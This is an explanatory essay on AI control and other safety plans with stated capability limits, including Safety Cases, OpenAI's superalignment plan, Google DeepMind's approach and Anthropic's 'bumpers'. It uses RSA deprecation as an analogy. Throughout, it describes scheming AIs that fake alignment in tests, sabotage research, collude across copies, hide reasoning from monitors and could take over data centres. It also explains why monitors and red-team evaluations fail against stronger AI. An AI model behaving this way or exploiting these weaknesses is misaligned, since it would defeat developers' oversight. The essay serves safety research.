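# AI control and other safety schemes with a stated capability limit: intended scope or fatal flaw?

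## What AI control claims, and the limit its authors state

AI control is an approach to AI safety that tries to make sure an AI cannot cause a catastrophe even if it is trying to get around the safety measures. Its standard defence is *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, published in January 2024 by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which does technical research on AI safety. In the essay, they also gave control a capability limit, meaning a level of AI ability above which they no longer expect it to work. Several other safety proposals have such a limit, but control is the best known.

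When the essay appeared, control was mainly a proposal. Companies have since begun to use it, so the limit now applies to safeguards in operation. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a conference it ran with Redwood Research that April, gives several examples. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use, and has detected some misbehaviour but no scheming. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security to find weak points.

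### Scheming, and two defences against it

AI control addresses the danger of scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training and tests in order to gain power later. Unlike most software faults, a scheming AI would hide from the people looking for it, and it might also sabotage the experiments its developers run to test its safety. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of safety, because a loyal AI and a scheming one would both pass.

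Greenblatt and Shlegeris distinguish two lines of defence. Alignment means making sure an AI does not want to cause harm or subvert its developers in the first place. (In their essay they use the word narrowly, for making sure that models are not scheming. Other writers, as in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, apply it to any AI goals that conflict with human values.) Control means making sure that a scheming AI would fail. If a developer uses both, scheming leads to catastrophe only when both break down:

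P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the AI is scheming) × P(it succeeds, given that it is scheming)

Control assumes that the AI is scheming and tries to lower the chance that it succeeds, whereas alignment work tries to lower the chance that the AI is scheming at all. Control measures generally combine oversight of the AI's work with restrictions on what it can do.

The case for working on control rests largely on what developers can measure. In an interview with Filan (2024), *27 - AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt pointed out that nobody knows how AIs represent intentions internally or what would change them. He said it is unclear whether training an AI on better feedback would make it more or less likely to work against its developers. Ability is easier to study. In a control evaluation, a team of people acting as the attacker looks for the best strategies the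 AI could follow, trains the AI to carry them out, and estimates how often they would end in disaster. The team doesn't need to know what the AI wants. In *AI Control*, Redwood Research's current summary of the agenda, the central point is still that developers test whether a model could defeat the safeguards, not whether it is inclined to.

If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe below 1% for a scheming AI, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would guess that the real chance was more like 5% to 20%, since the evaluators may have missed an attack or misjudged the AI's abilities. In Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*, they use the writer Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 25% as an example of the chance of scheming. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of roughly 1% to 5%. The inputs are guesses, so the product is only an illustration, but it gives a fair idea of control's aim, which is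 to make a dangerous situation a good deal less dangerous using methods that need no scientific breakthrough.

The 2024 essay roughly estimates that AI control would take 10% of a company's resources when AI help has doubled the company's speed, but warns that good estimates are hard to make before anyone has seriously tried.

### Who does the checking, and what the AI is for

Control depends on what its authors call trusted labour, meaning the humans and weaker AIs that developers can rely on to check a stronger AI. Shlegeris told Filan that he uses "trusted" for models too incompetent for anyone to worry that they are scheming, so the word does not imply good character. His example in 2024 was GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. He argued that its answers to questions about seizing power were not very smart, and added that he wished he had a better argument. If developers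 could not rule out scheming even in fairly weak models, only humans would be left to do the checking. Greenblatt and Shlegeris write that they would be much more pessimistic about control if models at that level were already colluding.

The reason to use an AI that one does not trust at all is the work it could do. The authors call AI "transformatively useful" if it can substantially reduce the risk from later AI, chiefly by speeding up safety research. They have in mind a speed-up of perhaps 30 times in research and some other tasks. Such AI could work on alignment, repair security holes, or help governments monitor agreements about AI development. The authors think that any AI able to do all this could probably also cause a catastrophe if nobody restrained it.

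Proponents of AI control think AI could be both dangerous and transformatively useful without being a superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every domain that matters. They expect AI to reach that point before it becomes too capable to control. Their proposal depends on this gap and targets the earliest AIs within it.

### Why catching the AI counts as success

The goal of AI control is weaker than permanent safety. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want developers to ensure that a scheming AI does not cause a catastrophe before they catch it. This goal is met if no catastrophe happens, or if the developers first catch the AI in an act that is strong, direct evidence of scheming.

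*Catching AIs red-handed* counts a catch as a success, even though it means the company has been running an AI that was working against it, because the catch gives developers an example of scheming, which until then was a hypothesis about which reasonable people disagreed. The example makes developers likelier to shut the AI down and may make government action easier to get. They can also study the attempt and strengthen their defences. People who worry about AI often observe that humanity may have only one chance to get the first critical test right. A scheming AI faces the same pressure, since a failed attempt could ruin its later chances.

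This affects how the risks add up. Shlegeris gave an example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. Suppose a company uses an AI in 100 different settings, and an attempt at sabotage in any of them has a 10% chance of success. If catching the AI once is enough to stop it, the developers have a 90% chance of stopping it at its first attempt, however many settings there are. Disaster would be nearly certain only if the AI could keep trying after being caught.

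The calculation is correct only if catching the AI is decisive, and Shlegeris doubted that in the same interview. Someone who already put the chance of scheming at 30% would move to 100%, only about a threefold increase. Sceptics might dismiss the incident as one more case of AIs doing strange things, and a rival company could say that the developer had rigged the AI to misbehave. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* goes further and asks researchers to consider developers who knowingly keep using a scheming AI. Catching the AI is still somewhat useful then, because the developers learn from the attempt, but it is no longer decisive. The success condition is partly a prediction about how companies and governments will behave.

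Control also works better against some kinds of harm than others. An AI that tries to break into its company's data centre does something rare and incriminating, but one that deliberately does mediocre safety research, month after month, may never do any single thing its developers could catch. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that this chronic sabotage is a very different problem and that his group had had much more trouble studying it. He still counts it as part of what control should address. It matters a great deal because control is meant to get useful research out of AIs that may be hostile.

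### The comparison with disloyal employees

Greenblatt and Shlegeris base their approach on ordinary corporate security. A large company cannot guarantee that every employee is loyal. If it takes security seriously, it assumes that some are not, works out the most damaging things they could do, and ensures that certain guarantees hold anyway. For an AI company, one such guarantee might be that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, never leave its servers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want companies to treat their AIs the same way, by continuing to try to make them loyal while also preparing to be safe if that fails.

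Specialists in personnel security have drawn the same comparison. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) starts from a definition of an insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust by exploiting legitimate access, and finds that the definition still works when "entity" replaces "person".

The comparison with human insiders is imperfect, and Redwood's own researchers have described many of the differences. Shlegeris guesses that fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a colleague who reviews a suspicious request is very probably loyal. But if one copy of an AI model is scheming, the others may well be scheming too, as Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* explains, so a developer cannot simply have them check one another. Shlegeris also imagines a company with about 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest AI, each working some 15 times faster than a person.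 In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, he concludes that such AIs combine the hard parts of two security problems. They need the broad access that a company gives its engineers, and they outnumber their overseers as a website's users outnumber its staff.

In other respects, a company is better placed against an AI than against a spy. A developer controls nearly all the information that reaches its AIs, whereas spies can go home and talk privately with each other and their handlers. Catching one copy of a scheming AI also casts suspicion on every other copy, but one exposed spy is little evidence about the rest of the staff.

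The comparison between a scheming AI and a human spy is weakest on ability, and it gets weaker as AI improves. A security team has a decent idea of what spies and disloyal employees can do, because they are human and about as intelligent as the people guarding against them. Redwood Research notes that a scheming AI might have superhuman skills that its developers have failed to discover.

### The limit

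Greenblatt and Shlegeris stated the limit in their 2024 essay, well before the best-known criticism of it. They wrote that control will not work for "arbitrarily powerful AIs" and called it "a fundamentally limited approach". They expect that as AI gets stronger, no practical set of measures will control it, and developers will eventually be unable to tell reliably whether their measures work. Both problems would arise because the capability gap between trusted labour and the AIs it has to check would grow too large.

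Developers must therefore eventually replace control with methods that keep working as AI improves. The obvious candidate is alignment good enough that the AIs do not scheme at all. Until those methods exist, the authors want companies to hold off on building wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker AI can do the critical work. The full proposal thus combines control for the early AIs, research to produce a successor to control, and restraint in the meantime. Shlegeris later said that "AI control isn’t a complete game plan and doesn’t claim to be."

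Google DeepMind takes much the same position in its *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026). It expects control to stop being feasible for vastly superintelligent AI, but argues that developers need it as a backup to alignment while their models match people or are "moderately above human level". Again, the hope is to use the controlled AIs for alignment research.

Phrases such as "arbitrarily powerful" and "moderately above human level" do not specify where the limit falls, and Shlegeris has since suggested that it is somewhat higher than a reader of the 2024 essay might suppose. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that most of the risk comes from AI stronger than control is meant to handle. Shlegeris replied that control techniques probably still reduce the risk from models that are "moderately superintelligent", adding "whatever that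 means". He repeated the point to 80,000 Hours, but warned that much more powerful AIs might follow soon afterwards and that none of the techniques would work on them.

On this account, control gradually stops working over a range of AI ability, and it might still be worth having near the top of that range. Shlegeris gives the example of a measure that cuts an AI's chance of taking over a data centre from 30% to 15%, which he thinks sounds pretty good. It is good compared with 30%, but a company choosing between running such an AI and leaving it switched off would be comparing 15% with zero.

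Does the admission of a limit refute the proposal, or does it describe it?

A critic can argue that this capability limit refutes the proposal, because the AIs most likely to cause a disaster are the ones that control cannot contain. On this view, a safeguard that stops working before the greatest danger arrives leaves the main problem unsolved, and it may encourage people to keep building AI in the meantime.

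A defender can answer that the capability limit is part of the proposal's intended scope, because Greenblatt and Shlegeris offered control only for the first AIs that are both very dangerous and very useful. If people can safely use those AIs to develop the methods that stronger ones require, control will have served its purpose by the time it fails.

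## What separates an intended limit from a fatal flaw

Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming company Twitch and OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, objected in the discussion of Greenblatt and Shlegeris's essay that a defender facing an ever stronger adversary will eventually lose. Control treats the AI as a possible adversary, and AI keeps getting stronger, so on this view control will eventually fail.

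Some arithmetic shows how serious the objection is. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of defeating its controls and causing a catastrophe. After 20 generations, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 36%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Shear's adversary is worse than this, because its chance of success rises with each generation. If pₙ is the risk from generation n, given that the world has survived until then, lasting safety requires the risks to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite:

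P(no catastrophe, ever) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… > 0 only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite

Control alone cannot reduce the risks from later generations of AI, since the researchers who proposed it expect it to fail against strong enough AI. Either something else must reduce those risks, or developers must stop building new generations.

Shear hopes for AI that cares about people. In a separate remark that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #57: All the AI News That's Fit to Print*, he wrote that care is the only approach that is stable in the long term, because it can survive reflection. Mowshowitz replied that stability within one mind is not enough. If powerful AIs compete and some care more than others, caring will last only if it is an advantage. Shear's alternative may therefore also have a limit, set by competition instead of capability.

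### Two answers to Shear

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, answered that control is incremental and complements alignment, so improving either reduces the risk while the other is unfinished. But on this view, control's long-run value depends on alignment. If alignment research makes no progress while control holds, Shear's conclusion still follows, but later.

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, suggested a way to add up such partial contributions. People who worry about AI often quote their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe. Clymer's "g(doom)" is the level of capability at which disaster occurs. Each piece of safety work can add to that level, so it can be valuable without being effective at every level of capability.

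If control raises g(doom) by Δ, and capability grows by r a year on the same scale, control delays disaster by Δ/r years. When progress is twice as fast, the same measures delay it half as long. Shear is right about any finite g(doom) as long as capability keeps growing. Clymer's sum matters if the extra time lets somebody develop a method that works at much higher levels of capability, or lets governments agree to stop.

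The addition is only approximate, because two measures that depend on the same human reviewers may fail at about the same point, in which case the second adds little. A single scale of capability is also a simplification. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. An AI could then seem safely below g(doom) on most tests while being above it in the one skill that matters for escaping control.

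### How cryptographers handle a limit

Cryptographers routinely use safeguards that they expect to stop working. One is RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature invented in 1977. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Finding them is always possible in principle, so a key of a given length is secure only against an attacker with limited computing power.

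For large keys, the best known method on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve, whose running time grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Standards bodies use such estimates, with a margin for progress, to decide when users should stop using a key length. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) disallowed 1024-bit RSA keys for creating digital signatures after 2013. Public attacks were still well short of that length in 2020, when a French and American team factored an 829-bit number from a set of public challenges. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) gives the computing time as 2,700 years on a single processor core, and the minimum key length in current practice as 2,048 bits. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, said regular records are needed to update recommended key sizes.

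The 829-bit record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI coding agents. The job took about 4,900 days of GPU time and cost an estimated $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260*. Lu used a known algorithm, and the gain came from better engineering. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit challenge number RSA-896 with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

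*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis said 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of GPUs in data centres. This is consistent with the formula, which makes a 1024-bit key about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896 and about 80 times as hard as Lu's number. At Lu's prices, factoring a 1024-bit key would cost a little over $30 million. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA, estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896.

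A 1024-bit RSA key that protected a transaction in 2000 did what its owner needed. A company that still relies on one in 2026 has a serious problem because it kept using the key more than a decade after NIST told people to stop, not because RSA's design is flawed.

Even cryptographers cannot always say exactly where a limit lies. In September 2026, researchers in San Diego and France described an attack on "textbook" RSA, a bare form of the method still used in some privacy services and security devices. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack cuts the estimated work from 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵ for a 1024-bit key, and from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰ for a 2048-bit key. The second reduction is a factor of about four million, so anyone who had treated the old estimate as exact would have been badly wrong. The attack is still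 far from a general break, because it needs billions of queries to a system that holds the key.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's AI agents improved on the best known attack on 1024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600, as *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports. That attack also works only under particular conditions, and it does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more. People who had already moved to longer keys had little to fear, because they had kept a margin and did not need to predict which discovery would use it up.

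### Where the comparison with RSA fails

When an RSA key gets too weak, its owner can replace it with a longer one. Moving from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the owner's slowest calculations take roughly eight times as long but, by the formula, makes the attacker's job about a billion times as hard. AI control can't be strengthened indefinitely this way, because adding more of the same measures eventually stops helping. Its replacement has to be something different, chiefly alignment that works on much stronger AI, which nobody has yet.

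The expected end of RSA is a closer parallel. A large enough quantum computer could factor even long keys quickly, so NIST plans to deprecate RSA by 2030 and disallow it by 2035. Here too, the successor has to be a different kind of system. But NIST published its first standards for such systems in 2024, while the largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored by the relevant quantum method is 21. The successor arrived well before the danger, although it may have weaknesses of its own. A panel of 21 cryptographers has already had to assess findings by Anthropic about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards.

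Testing is also easier in cryptography. Researchers can try to factor a challenge number in public without endangering anyone, and testing doesn't change how hard the number is to factor, whereas a scheming AI might hide the ability its developers are trying to measure.

### Five conditions

Critics' objections to AI control, and the difficulties admitted by the researchers who proposed it, suggest five conditions under which a safety scheme's capability limit marks its intended scope. If a scheme doesn't meet them, the limit is a flaw in the plan, even if it is stated openly.

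1. Something worth doing lies below the limit. Short RSA keys gave their users years of secure communication. Control is supposed to give developers useful work from transformatively useful AI, but *The Problem* disputes that AI will stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. If it passes through that level in weeks, there may be little time to use it. One of the comments on *The Problem* makes the opposite case: if AIs with broadly human skills exist for several years first, wildly superhuman AI will arrive in a crucially different world, because those earlier AIs will already be there.

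2. People can locate the limit before they cross it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris raised this problem themselves when they wrote that developers will eventually be unable to tell reliably whether their measures work. An exact figure isn't necessary, as the history of RSA shows, but a developer does need a warning that comes early enough to act on and a margin for what the tests have missed.

3. The work done below the limit changes what happens above it. This is the part of Shear's objection that survives Ngo's answer, since holding off a weaker adversary does not by itself help against a stronger one. Wentworth's argument that most of the risk comes from AI beyond control's reach has the same consequence. Controlled AIs would meet this condition if they helped to produce an alignment method that worked on their successors, or evidence that persuaded governments to halt development. A method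 that worked only on AIs of their own level would not be enough. RSA has a version of this problem too, because an eavesdropper can record a message today and decrypt it once the key is weak enough. A short key is therefore a poor choice for a secret that must last 50 years, even if nobody can break it now.

4. Using the scheme does not make the later failure worse. People who protected their messages with 1024-bit keys did not thereby make factoring easier. Developers who use controlled AIs may speed up the creation of AIs that they cannot control, and some critics argue that delay itself makes the eventual failure more severe.

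5. Use stops at the limit. Shear's conclusion depends on developers continuing to build stronger AI, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that control requires restraint. *There Is No IQ for AI* describes a line of thought that could undermine it. Some people oppose a pause now because they expect later warning shots, meaning visible AI failures short of catastrophe, to make coordination easier. The same argument for waiting would be available at each new level of capability. NIST dealt with a similar temptation by publishing dates, but its users could switch to longer keys and carry on much as before. An AI company that stopped at control's limit would have to leave its most capable system unused, or not build it, until a successor to control was ready.

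These conditions partly depend on one another. Developers cannot reliably stop at a limit they cannot locate, and stopping does little good in the long run if the earlier work has no bearing on stronger AI. Failing some conditions is also worse than failing others. A scheme with nothing useful below its limit mostly wastes effort, but one that makes later failure worse could leave people in more danger than if they had never used it.

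## Other safety proposals that state a capability limit

AI control is one of several safety proposals with a stated capability limit. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a researcher at Anthropic each published a plan built around AI of roughly human or expert ability. Under all three plans, AI would do much of the safety work beyond that level. A fourth document, on how a developer could justify calling an AI safe, explains why such plans stop working above some level of capability.

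### Four reasons to believe an AI is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, borrow a practice from British industry. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. For instance, an AI developer might have to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a given period is below 0.1%. The paper sorts the possible arguments into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

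| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | How far the argument scales |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | Weak |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Moderate to strong |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | Moderate or strong, depending on the method |
| Deference | The head of the security service says it is safe | Strong |

An argument scales moderately if it still works for AIs that could automate half the cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. It scales strongly if it still works for AIs whose combined output people cannot reliably check.

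The inability argument fails first because AIs become more dangerous as they become more useful. An AI that could do half of a country's cognitive work could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet, so its developer could no longer argue that it is unable to cause harm.

Control lasts longer because the developer can add restrictions. Suppose each attempt at catastrophe succeeds with probability s and fails visibly with probability c, and the developer withdraws all its AIs after the first visible failure. If the AI keeps trying and the attempts are independent, then

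P(success before a catch) = s / (s + c)

With s at 1% and c at 49%, the risk is 2%. If a more capable AI raises s to 10% and lowers c to 30%, the risk rises to 25%. Clymer and colleagues warn that real attempts would not be independent, because an AI might learn from an attempt that nobody noticed.

The developer also has to estimate s and c, by having a team play the part of the AI. The team has advantages, including private knowledge of the safeguards and many chances to revise its attacks. But an AI that does superhuman work might make plans the team would never think of, and then the estimates would mean little. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies the same ordering to AIs that manipulate people, and places the difficulty earlier, at about the level of human experts. Control may therefore reach its limit at different capability levels for different kinds of harm.

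A trustworthiness argument claims that the AI would behave well even with a clear opportunity to cause a disaster, so it doesn't need the AI to be weak. But the evidence for this claim gets weaker as capability rises. Developers can test an AI on work that people know how to check, but they will want to use it for work that people can't, such as a thousand pages of dense technical research. Good behaviour in the tests may not carry over to that work.

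One response is to show that the AI isn't faking good behaviour, but this is convincing only while its real tasks resemble the tests. Another is to read the AI's beliefs from its internal workings. This could scale much further, but when the paper appeared, nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs or shown that language models have beliefs of their own, rather than just a model of what internet users believe.

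Eventually people may be unable to assess the safety case at all, and would then defer to AI advisers whose judgment is at least as good as their own. The developer would still need a reason to think the advisers are honest, and the main candidate is a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and his co-authors suggest developing such advisers by "bootstrapping", in which trusted AIs help build slightly stronger ones, so that no single step takes the developer far beyond what it has tested.

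The four types overlap in practice. For example, a control argument that relies on an AI monitor already needs some reason to trust the monitor. The order describes which type of argument matters most at each stage, and the later ones are mostly unfinished. None of the paper's 16 example arguments receives the top rating for all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

### Handing the problem to an automated researcher

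OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that its existing alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence, because they depended on people judging an AI's work and people "won’t be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Its first goal was therefore a less capable system, "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step.

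The plan didn't specify the successor method, only who would find it. Jan Leike, who led the work with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that they would ask the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the work said that the team never got close to the promised share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% or 5% in each of four years. The New Yorker later put the actual figure at around 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew.

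Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left OpenAI by August 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts superalignment as the first of three safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved.

OpenAI never tried the plan at the promised scale, so we can't learn much from this history about whether it could have worked. We can see a practical weakness in any scheme that needs a successor, which is that someone has to fund the successor while the company has more profitable uses for its chips.

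OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team disbanded. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline for solving the whole problem. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still wants to build such a system and work with it on alignment.

Pachocki's essay also describes a more immediate limit. OpenAI has mainly checked how its models' alignment holds up in new situations by monitoring their written reasoning, but its evaluations show that it can rely on this less and less. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

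In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Infobae's *Debemos garantizar que las personas sigan teniendo el control* (2026) points out that the limit is a margin over human intelligence that can widen, rather than a fixed ceiling.

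Altman and Brockman also argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. That is a considerable change from 2023. If they are right, solving alignment would not by itself remove the limit.

### Planning for the next few steps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It covers "Exceptional AGI", which at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

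They chose this level for illustration and say that no single level marks where the various risks begin. They also expect their oversight methods to work on AI moderately more capable than its overseers, though perhaps not on superintelligence, which they leave to future research.

The plan also sets aside "goal drift", in which an AI's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. This could undo the effect of safety training. The Google DeepMind researchers thought the models of 2025 learned too little during use for drift to be a near-term danger, and asked developers to keep measuring how well models learn this way.

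They stop there because they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI ability will not make large, sudden jumps if the computing power, data and research effort behind it grow gradually. They cite historical evidence that such jumps are rare in technology, and a finding that researchers could predict scores on broad tests of AI ability to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in computing power. If progress is this regular, developers should be able to foresee the next dangers and can leave the more distant ones until they know more.

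The assumption concerns progress per unit of input, however, and says nothing about the calendar. Once AI does the research, its own improvement adds to the research effort. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips stays fixed:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is greater than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. Real systems would hit some other constraint first, but progress could become extremely fast before then.

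Estimates of λ/β leave both possibilities open. For computer chess it is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software the median estimate is above 1, but the data are too limited to rule out a value below 1. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which would slow progress, and growth in the number of chips, which would speed it up.

Google DeepMind plans to respond to fast AI progress by using AI to speed up safety research as well. For superintelligence, the plan relies on bootstrapping, in which already aligned AIs design and align their successors.

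The paper adds that only an aligned model makes bootstrapping possible, because it would "try its best" to align the next one. This condition matters for AI control, which aims to stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm. A model stopped from doing so could still do poor research, and sabotage of novel research may be hard to detect. In its 2026 control roadmap, Google DeepMind nevertheless hopes to use controlled AIs for alignment research. The two positions are compatible, but the 2025 paper gives reasons to expect less from a controlled AI's research than from an aligned AI's.

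### Trial and error, while people can still see the errors

Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay, proposes a plan for early AGI that assumes nobody will understand alignment properly in time. It compares developers to a child bowling for the first time, who aims poorly but has bumpers to keep the ball out of the gutters. The bumpers for AI are perhaps half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment. If one of them gives a warning, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Monitoring continues after release.

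Bowman's proposal is for systems about as capable as human experts in at least some key areas. Above that level, he expects two assumptions to start failing. Existing methods may no longer align the AI, so the cycle of testing and retraining might never end. And an AI much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past every bumper, so passing the tests would no longer show that it was aligned.

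A little probability shows how the two failures combine. Let m be the chance that a training run produces a misaligned model, and e the chance that such a model passes all the tests. If aligned models always pass, then

P(misaligned, given that it passed) = m × e / (m × e + 1 − m)

If the prior probability of misalignment (m) is 10% and a misaligned model has a 5% chance of passing the tests (e), a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being misaligned. Raising m to 90% increases that chance to 31%, even though the tests are as good as before. If e also rises to 50%, the chance is 82%.

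Bowman points out another limit, which the AI could reach without becoming more capable. Each round of retraining selects for models that the tests fail to catch. He thinks it plausible that excellent and varied tests could stay reliable through thousands of rounds, but a developer with only two or three tests might be unable to rely on them after a handful of rounds.

He admits that finding the capability limit would not be trivial, though he expects ability tests and warning signs from earlier models to help. Beyond that limit, the plan again relies on automated safety research. By the time AI becomes too capable for the bumpers, developers should have early AGI systems that can do much of this research at the level of human experts.

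### Levels, properties and successors

Bowman and Google DeepMind describe their limits mainly as levels of capability. Such limits are hard to apply when an AI's skills are uneven. For example, Bowman's bumpers could fail against an AI that was much better than people at reasoning about AI safety but still worse than experts at other things. Pachocki writes that it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable AI is as it overtakes people in more areas.

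Other limits are properties of a system or of the people overseeing it. Clymer and his co-authors ask whether people can still evaluate an AI's output, and OpenAI now asks whether they can monitor it. Developers can test more directly for these properties, which may change for reasons other than capability. For example, part of the decline in monitoring that Pachocki describes comes from models mixing their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise.

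The proposals also differ in how much they say about what happens beyond their capability limits. *Safety Cases* names a type of argument for every stage, although the later ones depend on unfinished research. Google DeepMind names a process, bootstrapping, but offers little more than a promise to monitor for goal drift. OpenAI's 2023 plan and Bowman's essay mostly name the researcher who is supposed to find the answer. Altman and Brockman propose thresholds but don't specify which safeguards would justify going beyond them.

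All three company plans therefore need much the same kind of AI at the same moment, one good enough to do safety research and aligned enough for people to rely on the results. If developers can't build it, all three plans will fail. AI control partly hedges against that, because it is meant to get useful research even from an AI that nobody has shown to be trustworthy.

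## Why control fails above some level of capability

AI control depends on trusted labour to recognise dangerous work and predict what a hostile AI might try. Both jobs get harder as the AI becomes more capable relative to that labour.

### The gap between the checkers and the AI

Humans get better at checking AI models slowly, if at all, and developers can't simply have the newest models help with the checking. Redwood Research explained in a 2024 essay that developers can so far confidently rule out scheming only in models that are incapable of it, so a trusted model has to stay below the level at which scheming becomes plausible. The models it checks have no such limit, so unless somebody finds another basis for trust, the capability gap between them widens with each generation.

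Oversight weakens when an AI is much more capable than its reviewer. A reviewer who can't tell harmful work from harmless work can approve it, reject it or spend longer on it. Rejecting everything is safe, but then the developer gets nothing out of the AI. This is why Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that control of very powerful models would be "unaffordably inefficient" rather than strictly impossible. The capability limit depends partly on how much useful work the developer is willing to give up.

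The gap also makes control evaluations less reliable. The red team, which plays the attacker, must find attacks at least as good as the AI's own. Otherwise, its failure to find one that works is weak evidence that the AI would fail too. The team's advantages, such as unlimited time to think, can make up for a modest gap in ability, but they don't grow as the AI improves.

Oversight and testing are also likely to fail together. If a reviewer would not recognise an attack, the testing team may well not have thought of it either. The developer could then get a reassuring test result just as the safeguards stopped working.

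One of the team's advantages depends on how AIs are built. People can read an AI's long reasoning if the AI does it in ordinary language, but not if it does it in a hidden internal form. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that control could cope with the equivalent of three months of human thinking in this hidden form, but not 1,000 years. They called hidden reasoning one of the main reasons that even the first transformatively useful AIs might be uncontrollable. Pachocki has described a decline in how far OpenAI can rely on its models' written reasoning, which makes that worry more pressing.

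The researchers think it exceedingly unlikely that any version of control would work on arbitrarily powerful AI, because the AI would know things that its overseers had no way to find out. They have not proved, however, that control must fail at some level of capability.

### Why a measured 1% may mean 5% to 20%

The weakness of the tests is the reason for Greenblatt and Shlegeris's correction, which turns a measured risk below 1% from a scheming AI into perhaps 5% to 20%. They don't derive the range, but a simple formula shows how one like it could arise. Let m be the measured risk, q the chance that the evaluation missed something important, and r the risk if it did:

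true risk = (1 − q) × m + q × r

If the measured risk m is 1%, the chance q that the test is wrong is 10%, and the risk r if it is wrong is 50%, the true risk is about 6%. With q at 25% and r at 75%, it is nearly 20%. Most of the risk in both cases comes from the possibility that the test is wrong, so beyond a certain point, lowering the measured risk does little to reduce the true risk unless the test also improves. In the first case, safeguards that cut the measured risk from 1% to 0.1% would lower the true risk only from 6% to about 5%.

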